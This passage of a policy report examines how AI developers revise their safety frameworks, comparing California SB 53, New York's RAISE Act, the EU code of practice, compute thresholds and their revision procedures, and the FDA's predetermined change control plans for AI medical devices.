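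xAI's revision has a more suspicious feature, which Stelling and colleagues mention in a footnote. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, and the August version did not. In July, between the two, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI also released that model without a model card (a published description of a model and its test results), although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

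The disappearance of a threshold a month after a model exceeds it fits the rationalization objection, but there are two reasons to be cautious about that explanation. xAI had called the February text a draft, so changes were to be expected. xAI may also have learned something from Grok 4. If a model passes a threshold and its developer finds on closer inspection that the model isn't dangerous, the threshold was probably too low. But the honest response would then be to raise or replace the threshold and publish the evidence.

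### Why a missing explanation matters

Stelling and colleagues do not accuse either company of bad faith. They point out that a company may weaken a sentence for several reasons. It may have learned that its original commitment was badly calibrated, simplified the public document while its internal practice stayed the same or even improved, or decided to do less. An outsider who has only the two versions can't tell which of these happened. They consider this ambiguity most relevant when a company changes its framework close to an important release.

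Stelling and colleagues contrast the xAI and Google DeepMind revisions with Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, a bigger change than any in SaferAI's comparison, but it published a long explanation. The researchers conclude that companies can explain their revisions.

Anthropic's experience also shows how much an explanation can leave out. Its log entry on ASL-3 security did not mention that some staff had thought the stricter standard unrealistic. Still, critics can test even an incomplete reason. Greenblatt could answer Anthropic's argument about insiders point by point, and Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite drew detailed replies, but critics cannot respond in this way to the phrase "historical rates".

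The comparison is limited evidence about the industry because it covers only two companies. SaferAI's tables also list only changes that lowered a score, so they don't show whether other parts of the frameworks became stricter. Zhu's larger sample suggests that the problem is common, since the developers' own accounts omitted most of the weakenings in it.

### The duties in law

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. These are developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models pass a compute threshold.

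*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the developer revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update.

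California's statute requires companies to review their frameworks every year, but lets them decide afterward to change nothing. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, makes this duty sound stricter by saying that companies must update their frameworks every year. OpenAI conceded in August 2026 that its Preparedness Framework was out of date. A yearly review rule would have required OpenAI to look at the document, but would have let it decide whether to change anything.

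New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies these provisions almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Developers must carry out the same yearly review and have the same 30 days to publish a justification. But New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California asks only how the developer "approaches" it.

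In the EU, the duties come from the AI Act, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice. Companies that sign the code's Safety and Security chapter commit to a state-of-the-art framework. Once a model is on the market, they must assess at least every twelve months whether the framework is adequate and whether they have kept to it. They must do so sooner if they have reason to think the framework no longer works. Every update needs a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed, with a version number and a date. Companies must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming it.

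| | EU code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Scheduled review | At least every 12 months, sooner if there are grounds for doubt | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| What a change requires | A changelog for any update | The new text and a justification, if the change is material | The new text and a justification, if the change is material |
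| Who receives it, and when | The AI Office, within five business days | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The EU's rule requires reasons for more changes, because a company can't leave a change out of the changelog by deciding that it is immaterial. But the changelog goes to a regulator, and the public may never see the reasons, because the code calls for publishing a summary of the framework only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In the two American states, the reasons are public, but the company first judges which changes are material. Neither New York's list of definitions nor the California section that uses the word "material" defines it.

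In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that New York's final amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as a large developer. The EU's 3% penalty would be $3 billion for a company with a turnover of $100 billion.

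### The two revisions under these rules

The American laws were not in force when xAI and Google DeepMind made their changes. If a large developer made the same changes in California today, it would have to publish the new framework and a justification for any material change. xAI's withdrawal of outside testing would very probably count as material, because a framework must cover the use of third parties. So would the removal of all capability thresholds. Google DeepMind could argue that dropping "e.g. 2x" only clarified the text, and the attorney general would have to go to court to dispute this.

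The laws do not set a standard for the justification. The reasons in the middle column below are invented examples. Each might technically comply with the laws, but none would answer an outsider's questions.

| Change | A reason that might be enough | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| "2x" from 2020–2024 rates becomes "historical rates" | The pace of research is too hard to measure for a precise figure | The period the company now uses, the smallest acceleration that counts, and its latest estimate |
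| xAI drops its commitment to outside tests of safeguards | Outside access creates security risks | Whether outsiders tested the safeguards before, and whether they still do |
| xAI removes its capability thresholds | Test scores are a poor measure of danger | Grok 4's results against the old thresholds, and the date on which someone first proposed to remove them |

No authority in either state could refuse these changes. The attorney general can sue a developer that publishes no framework or no justification, or that violates its own framework. If the developer publishes a weak justification on time, there may be no violation to penalize.

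A dishonest reason is riskier for the company. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and California's law does the same. If a company wrote that it had dropped a threshold because of new research, but its internal messages showed that the new model had failed the test, the attorney general could use those messages in court. The risk of this should discourage invented reasons more than a public log alone does.

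Both laws exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. This is fair, but people who rationalize usually believe what they write. The laws can therefore catch a company that lies about its reasons, and perhaps one whose reasons are absurd, but would rarely catch a team that had talked itself into believing a plausible argument a week before a launch.

The timing helps such a team. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. A 30-day deadline would have let it withhold its justification until three weeks after the release, though it in fact published its reasons in time. At launch, a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the steps it took to follow its framework. Readers might struggle to understand that summary if the framework had changed and they had not yet seen the new version. A court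 might hold the company to the old text until it published the new one, but the statutes don't settle this.

New York law would have preserved most of the substance of one provision that xAI changed. The law requires developers to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police, within 24 hours. xAI would still have to report these incidents even if its framework says only that it "may" notify law enforcement. The duty to give reasons doesn't add to this protection, which comes from a legal minimum that xAI cannot amend.

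EU law comes closer to letting a regulator refuse a revision. The AI Office does not approve frameworks in advance, so a company could make any of these changes and send in the changelog. But the Commission can evaluate a model and, if it finds a serious systemic risk, require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can therefore act against the result of a bad revision, but only after the revision has taken effect, and it would have to show that the model was dangerous. Google signed the whole code in 2025, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Both companies made their revisions after the EU duties had begun, but almost a year before the Commission could impose fines.

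### Incentives and second documents

The American laws make a company's rules for revising its framework enforceable, a useful effect that their drafters may not have planned. A framework must describe how the company will revise it, and the company can be liable for breaking the framework. If it promises that its board will approve every change, or that it will wait two weeks before a loosening takes effect, the attorney general can enforce the promise. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own revision rule risked only embarrassment. Neither law requires a waiting period or outside approval, and a company that has adopted either can later remove it by following the existing procedure and publishing a justification.

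The same liability gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that forgets to update its safety case can be penalized if it wrote "we will update the safety case", but not if it wrote "we may". xAI and Google DeepMind moved to softer wording before California's law took effect. There is no evidence that they did so for fear of liability, but a cautious lawyer would now recommend the same edits. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, but reply that frameworks exist to provide this accountability. That is a good answer for the public, but it is less persuasive to a company that can choose its own wording, unless the law also requires some detail. New York's "in detail" requirement is a step in this direction, and the state's attorney general could argue that a phrase like "appropriate governance function" doesn't meet it.

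Companies can also keep a legal compliance document separate from their main safety policy. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two. OpenAI also keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. If only the compliance document counts as the framework in law, a company can change the thresholds in its main policy without having to justify the change, as long as the compliance document doesn't depend on them. Anthropic has kept a public log of changes to its main policy, so its 2026 amendments came with reasons whether or not the law required them. A company less willing to explain its changes could put its detailed thresholds in the voluntary document and only general language in the legal one.

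New York could close some of these gaps through the RAISE Act, which creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue rules, including further requirements for reporting and publication. The office could probably require developers to submit every version of their frameworks, mark the changes and list each one with its reason. That would reveal the silent edits SaferAI had to find by hand. The office would probably need a new law to veto changes, because that power would go well beyond reporting and publication. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

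According to the same article, both state laws could conflict with federal policy. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". A successful challenge could void an entire law, including its duty to justify changes.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists safety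 controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight as four layers of protection. The accord is "morally binding", so no court can enforce it, though it leaves room for later legislation.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines they agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

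None of these deadlines covers later changes to the standards. A company could adopt strict standards on 31 January, relax them on 1 February and still meet every deadline. The deadlines also don't require it to publish the standards, so outsiders might not notice the change.

Because the auditors are due to start a month before the standards are, they could still keep a copy of the standards' first version and report any later loosening to the board committee. Whether they do will depend on the contracts they sign in December with the companies that hire them.

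The accord could also gain some legal force under California law, which requires a company's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards and industry-consensus best practices. If the six companies' minimum standards came to count as an industry consensus, a developer that wrote them into its framework would have to publicly justify any material weakening within 30 days.

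## Compute thresholds in law and who may move them

The legal duties to publish a framework and justify changes to it apply only to developers of very large models, as measured by training compute. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and ten times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP, in California and New York. Whoever can change these thresholds can free a company from the duties, or impose them on another, even if the company's own policy stays the same.

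A compute threshold has a more modest purpose than a company's capability threshold, since it only picks out the models that somebody should examine for dangerous abilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say compute suits this purpose because it is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data, so lawmakers need one number instead of two, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

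Developers can also tell before training ends whether a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, because they allocate computing resources in advance, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding out. A compute threshold leaves less room for rationalization than a capability test does, because a count of arithmetic operations is harder to interpret generously than an ambiguous test result.

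Compute measures what went into a model, not what it can do. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" and gives the example of a chess program that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can do little except play chess.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their largest models, using a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation, began tracking large models partly because of this order and the EU's AI Act. President Trump revoked the order, including its threshold, in January 2025.

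### How a fixed number ages

The compute used for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold in about a year and a half. A threshold that only a few models exceed when lawmakers set it soon covers dozens.

Kumar and Manning report that in April 2025 Epoch AI's data showed about 30 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 with more than 10²⁶. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10²⁵ and 24 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 above 10²⁶ by 2026. The counts of existing models are also partly estimates, because many developers don't publish their training compute. To find models above 10²⁵, Epoch AI looked for those that scored at least as well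 on tests as models known to exceed that threshold, then estimated their compute.

Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability. Anthropic estimates that algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that first takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the EU's threshold, would take only about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later.

Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it reason for longer before it answers, or by adding scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and work in steps. Neither adds to its training compute. The European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks for reasons such as scaffolding or the number of people they reach.

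A compute threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability has to fall as that ability takes less compute to produce. Anyone who revises a threshold therefore has to choose between these aims, and the objection that thresholds become obsolete can support either a looser rule or a stricter one.

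### The EU's procedure

The EU's number is in the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, and the procedure for changing it is in *Article 97* of the EU AI Act. Together they work as follows:

1. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can contest the classification.
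2. When the number no longer reflects the state of the art, the Commission must amend it through a delegated act. This is a measure by which the Commission changes non-essential parts of a law, using a power that the law gives it.
3. The Commission consults experts from every member state before it adopts the act.
4. On adoption, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.
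5. Either body can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend this period by another three. The act can take effect sooner if both announce that they won't object.

The Commission received this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

This is much stronger external sign-off than any company in the earlier sections has accepted. Anthropic's trustees can only advise on amendments, but here either of two separate bodies can block one, and the Commission, which proposes the change, doesn't sell models. The waiting period would also prevent a change like Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard eight days before a launch. Still, Parliament and the Council consent by doing nothing, which requires less scrutiny than a vote to approve, and they can reject the Commission's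 figure but not amend it.

The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and raising it, which loosens the rule, is no harder than lowering it. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments that could justify an amendment. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because smaller training runs then produce the same abilities, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more developers can afford large runs. The Commission has said it could adjust the value or add further thresholds to keep singling out the most advanced models. While training runs keep growing, that aim is mostly a reason to raise the threshold.

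There is no public sign that the Commission had used this power by early December 2026, though it had plenty of prompting:

- **February 2026.** The Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex.
- **April 2026.** Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were about to pass a number based on the technology of 2023.
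- **July 2026.** Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They extended the list of delegated powers in Article 97 but left the 10²⁵ in place.

Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act in December, it would normally take effect only in March 2027.

The delay is more likely due to Article 51 setting no date for a review than to the right to object, since governments, which sit in the Council, were among those asking for a change. The Commission must act "when necessary", and it decides when that is. It would have to defend a new number before Parliament and the Council, but it doesn't have to explain why it has kept the old one, which a scheduled review would at least require.

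Waiting to change the threshold has some advantages. Bertuzzi describes a tension between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable, and a developer that plans a training run many months ahead has good reason to want a stable threshold. The Commission can also correct individual mistakes without changing the threshold. On its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its test results, number of users or the tools it can use. These decisions reduce the harm an outdated threshold does, but they also bring back some of the discretion that a fixed threshold removes, because the Commission makes them about a particular model whose developer will argue its case.

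The Commission has more freedom over a lower threshold. In its guidelines, it treats a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP. This figure only indicates where the law applies and does not bind developers. The Commission can revise it when it updates the guidelines, and Parliament and the Council have no right to object. It changed the figure once before publication, explaining in a footnote that the smaller models it had used as examples were research projects by non-commercial groups and not typical of what the law should cover. It has not yet revised the higher threshold, which triggers the heavier duties.

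### California and New York

California's lawmakers considered a power like the Commission's and dropped it. An earlier version of Senate Bill 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers removed several provisions, including this one, in response to opponents' concerns. They replaced it with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. The committee had said the attorney general's power was meant to keep the bill "responsive to technological advancements", and it used the same phrase for the recommendations.

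The California Legislature's *California § 22757.14* (2025) requires the department to assess recent developments by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must then recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. In doing so, it has to consider:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, adopting a federal definition where this fits the purposes of California's law
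- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify who is covered

The department sends its report to the Legislature, which must pass a new law to change the number. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the report as a yearly duty with no end date.

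California thus has the scheduled review that the EU lacks, but the department that carries it out can only recommend changes. The Legislature doesn't have to vote on the recommendations or explain why it ignores them. If the Legislature acts a year late, the largest training run may have grown four- or fivefold. The advantages are that the people who set the threshold answer to voters, and that a developer that wanted it changed would have to persuade a majority of legislators instead of one official.

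The listed factors also favour a convenient definition over a protective one. None of them concerns how dangerous models just below 10²⁶ FLOP have become, although the department could consider this as part of the recent evidence. The lawmakers acknowledged in the findings reproduced by AGORA that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require further legislation.

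New York has the same threshold and a similar procedure. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, requires a new state office to publish a yearly report from January 2028, with recommended updates to the law "if any". The text doesn't expressly let the office change the 10²⁶ threshold through its rules. The Act does address one way the threshold could become outdated, because it counts the compute a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It doesn't count the compute used to run the finished model.

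The final amendment also changed the definition of a large developer, replacing a compute-based test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster. In both states, a start-up that passes 10²⁶ FLOP therefore has much lighter duties than a large company, which limits the burden as more developers pass the compute threshold. However, a small company can build a dangerous model, and the revenue threshold, like the compute threshold, is a fixed number, so inflation and growth will slowly bring more companies above it.

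| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who proposes a change | The Commission | The Department of Technology, in a yearly report | The new state office, in a yearly report |
| Who decides | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Legislature | The Legislature |
| Date for a review | None | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | From January 2028, yearly |
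| Can an official add a model below the number? | Yes, by designation | No | No |

### Limits that follow the largest training run

An indexed threshold would adjust without waiting for a Commission or a legislature to act. Kumar and Manning compare fixed limits with "frontier-connected" thresholds, which depend on the largest training run to date. In their example, a regulator notes the size of the largest model at the start of a three-month period. The threshold then covers any model trained during that period that is at least one-tenth that size.

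They forecast how many models each kind of limit would cover. They start from the world's total computing power for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case, and assign 30–40% of it to training models for release. They then divide this share among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023, when most of the compute went to models close in size to the largest. The table shows medians from 1,000 simulations, with 90% intervals in brackets.

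| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total to date | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total to date | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The totals and the yearly figures aren't directly comparable. Subtracting each year's median total from the next suggests that the EU's limit would cover roughly 32 new models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The indexed limit would cover about 15 each year, so a regulator could plan its staffing around that number.

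The stability is less certain than the medians suggest. The intervals for the indexed limit are wide, and the actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Kumar and Manning's intervals contain all four counts, but this is a fairly weak test because they fitted their model to data from the same years. They also warn that their database leaves out less notable models, so the medians for fixed limits are probably too low. But some of the models they count would fall outside EU or American law, for instance because they are released only in China.

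### What happens when the largest run grows tenfold

Suppose there are four models. A took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, B took 2 × 10²⁶, C took 6 × 10²⁵ and D took 2 × 10²⁵. An indexed rule covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest. Then a developer trains a fifth model, E, with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as A.

| Rule | Limit before E | Models covered | Limit after E | Models covered |
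|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | A, B, C, D | 10²⁵ | A, B, C, D, E |
| Fixed at 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | A, B | 10²⁶ | A, B, E |
| A tenth of the largest run | 4 × 10²⁵ | A, B, C | 4 × 10²⁶ | A, E |

Under the indexed rule, the limit rises tenfold without anyone proposing or approving a change. Model A, which was the largest in the world until now, is barely covered. Models B and C are no longer covered, although their capabilities have not changed.

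A regulator could soften this by fixing a model's status at release. B and C would then keep their obligations, but a new model of the same size would have none, and it would probably be more capable. If the tenfold growth took a year and a half and algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, a new model with C's compute would perform like an older one trained with about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than B had, so the indexed rule would exempt a new model more capable than one it used to cover.

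The main advantage of indexing is that nobody has to decide when to move the threshold. An official can't delay the change, as the Commission has, and a company can't lobby for one in the weeks before a launch. Indexing also spares regulators from supervising an ever longer list of ordinary models, which answers the part of the obsolescence objection about wasted effort.

However, the developer of the largest model can still move the limit. Each time it trains a bigger model, it raises the limit for everyone, including for its own older models. Competition gives it reason enough to do this, even without a bad motive. Because the largest run to date can never get smaller, the limit can only rise, which makes it what this reference calls a one-way ratchet that only loosens. If better algorithms made small models dangerous, the formula would not lower the limit, and a legislature or regulator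 would have to step in.

Whether this matters depends on the danger. New and poorly understood abilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models, so it makes sense to watch those models for them. Society may also adapt to older models, which the Commission mentions as a reason the list of models with systemic risk may change over time. But if a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the weapon is just as deadly after a larger model comes out. A limit for that danger needs a backstop that doesn't depend on the frontier, such as a capability test or the EU's power to designate smaller models.

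In its first report, California's Department of Technology could recommend a threshold indexed to the compute of the largest training run. The factors it has to weigh include whether developers can plan ahead and whether outsiders can verify which models are covered. Because the limit would only rise, a developer whose planned model is below it at the start of training could be sure of staying below it. Verification would be much harder, because outsiders would need to know the compute of the largest run as well as that of the model in question, and the developer of the largest model may not have published the figure or even released the model. If the state overestimated the largest run by a factor of three, it would set the limit three times too high for every developer.

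## How the US regulator of medical devices approves future changes to AI products

The European Commission and California's Legislature decide on each change to a compute threshold when it comes up. For medical devices that contain AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead approve a change long before the manufacturer makes it, provided the changed product passes tests the FDA has also approved.

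Machine-learning software, such as a program that finds signs of disease in scans, usually improves when its maker retrains it on more data. But the maker generally needs another FDA review before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that wanted to retrain its software every six months would need a new review each time. If it didn't retrain the software, to avoid these reviews, hospitals would keep using a version that the company knew how to improve.

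In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed approving planned changes in advance, and Congress authorized this in December 2022. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, a maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan, a description of planned changes that the FDA has approved along with the device. The law covers every type of device, as FDA staff explained in a webinar, but the agency has written separate guidance for AI.

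The FDA may approve a plan only if the device is already safe and effective without any of the changes. A maker therefore can't sell an inadequate device by promising to improve it later, and if an update fails, there is always an acceptable version to keep using.

The law also guards against gradual decline. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In that comparison, a maker must use the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, and not one that has since changed under a plan. Otherwise small losses could add up from product to product, as they did in the example of three firms that each stayed just above their weakest rival. (A changed version can serve for comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.)

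### The three parts of a plan

The final guidance for AI products is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA (2025) reissued it in August 2025 with the same title and the same three parts. The guidance only recommends what a plan should contain, but once the FDA has authorized a plan, the maker has to follow it.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. A maker might plan to retrain on more data, accept images from other brands of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients it had too little data on at first. The maker also has to specify whether each update will be manual or automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

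The modification protocol describes how the maker will carry out and test these changes, including data collection, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of the update. It also contains the acceptance criteria, the results a new version must achieve. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the new version, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

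The maker should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the one before it. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases and each update may lower that rate by at most 2 percentage points. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could lower the rate to 80%. If it also compares each version with the original, no version may fall below 88%.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, because changes that are harmless separately may cause harm together. The maker also explains how the tests will keep the risks under control.

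### What needs a new submission

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA illustrates the limits with invented products:

| Software | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Using heat-sensing cameras, or offering a version to patients |
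| Flags chest X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube | Detecting more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Also detecting collapsed lungs, even if it does so just as accurately |
| Recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for patients with a particular condition | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |

A reference standard is the method that determines the right answer, such as a panel of specialists. In the ventilator example, the maker could not use the standard it had promised and had to choose another. The new standard might have been as good or better, but the maker can't decide that for itself. The obsolescence objection still applies under a plan, because tests go out of date too, and replacing one that the plan has fixed requires another review.

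Changing the plan itself will generally take a new submission as well, and the FDA recommends including a marked-up comparison with the old plan. A device maker that wants to relax its acceptance criteria therefore has to persuade the FDA. METR's template and Anthropic's policy lack this check, because the company can rewrite the revision rule by the same process it uses to change a threshold.

If a maker doesn't follow its plan, the device is generally considered "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, which makes it illegal to sell. The FDA can have such devices seized or seek a court order.

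### An alarm for intensive care

One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software to reduce false alarms. The false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that set off the alarm, can be lower than the original device's by no more than a fixed margin.

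The FDA does not specify the numbers. Suppose the original device catches 90% of emergencies, 20% of its alarms are false, and the margin is 3 percentage points. The maker must then show that a new version catches at least 87% of emergencies. The brackets below give the range of values that fit the test data.

| False alarms | Sensitivity | What the maker may do |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 89% (88–90%) | Release the update without asking the FDA, revise the labelling and inform users |
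| 8% | 84% (83–85%) | Record the failure and keep the old version |
| 12% | 89% (85–93%) | The same, because the true loss could be more than 3 points |
| 20% | 90% (89–91%), and the software can now predict an emergency before it begins | Make a new submission before claiming the new ability |

In the second row, the maker has a good argument for releasing the update anyway. Nurses who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to real ones, so more patients might survive even though the software misses more emergencies. The argument might be right, but the maker thought of it after seeing the results and can't release the update on that basis without convincing the FDA.

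The maker may rerun a failed test only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This is sensible if, say, someone loaded the wrong file, but the maker itself investigates the cause, so the rationalization objection applies here too.

### A real update

IMVARIA makes Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors can use it before resorting to a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorized Fibresolve and its change control plan in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which IMVARIA staff co-wrote, describes the first update under this plan.

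Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of this information is missing, the software uses version 1.

The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears.

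| | Fixed minimum | Largest loss allowed against version 1 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 10 points | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 10 points | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Version 2 found three more of the 83 patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms among the other 217. These differences are too small to show that version 2 is better, but it still passed because the company only had to rule out a loss of more than 10 points and meet the fixed minimums. If version 2 had failed, version 1 would have stayed in use.

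The limits were not very demanding, and a slightly worse version could have passed. A 10-point drop from version 1's sensitivity would have left 31%, barely above the fixed minimum. For specificity, the fixed minimum of 80% protects patients better than the margin, which alone would have allowed 76.6%. Some allowance is unavoidable with so few patients, because chance alone can move the results by several points.

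The choice of patients is a more serious weakness. IMVARIA tested version 2 on the same 300 patients it had used to validate version 1, so it knew how version 1 performed on them before it built version 2. It trained version 2 on other patients, which removes the most obvious way to cheat. But a company that tried enough versions on the same patients would eventually find one that did well by luck. The FDA recommends that makers who reuse test data explain how they will prevent this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their test was not a new, independent validation, but argue that a new clinical study for every revision would be far less efficient.

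### How common plans are, and what the public can see

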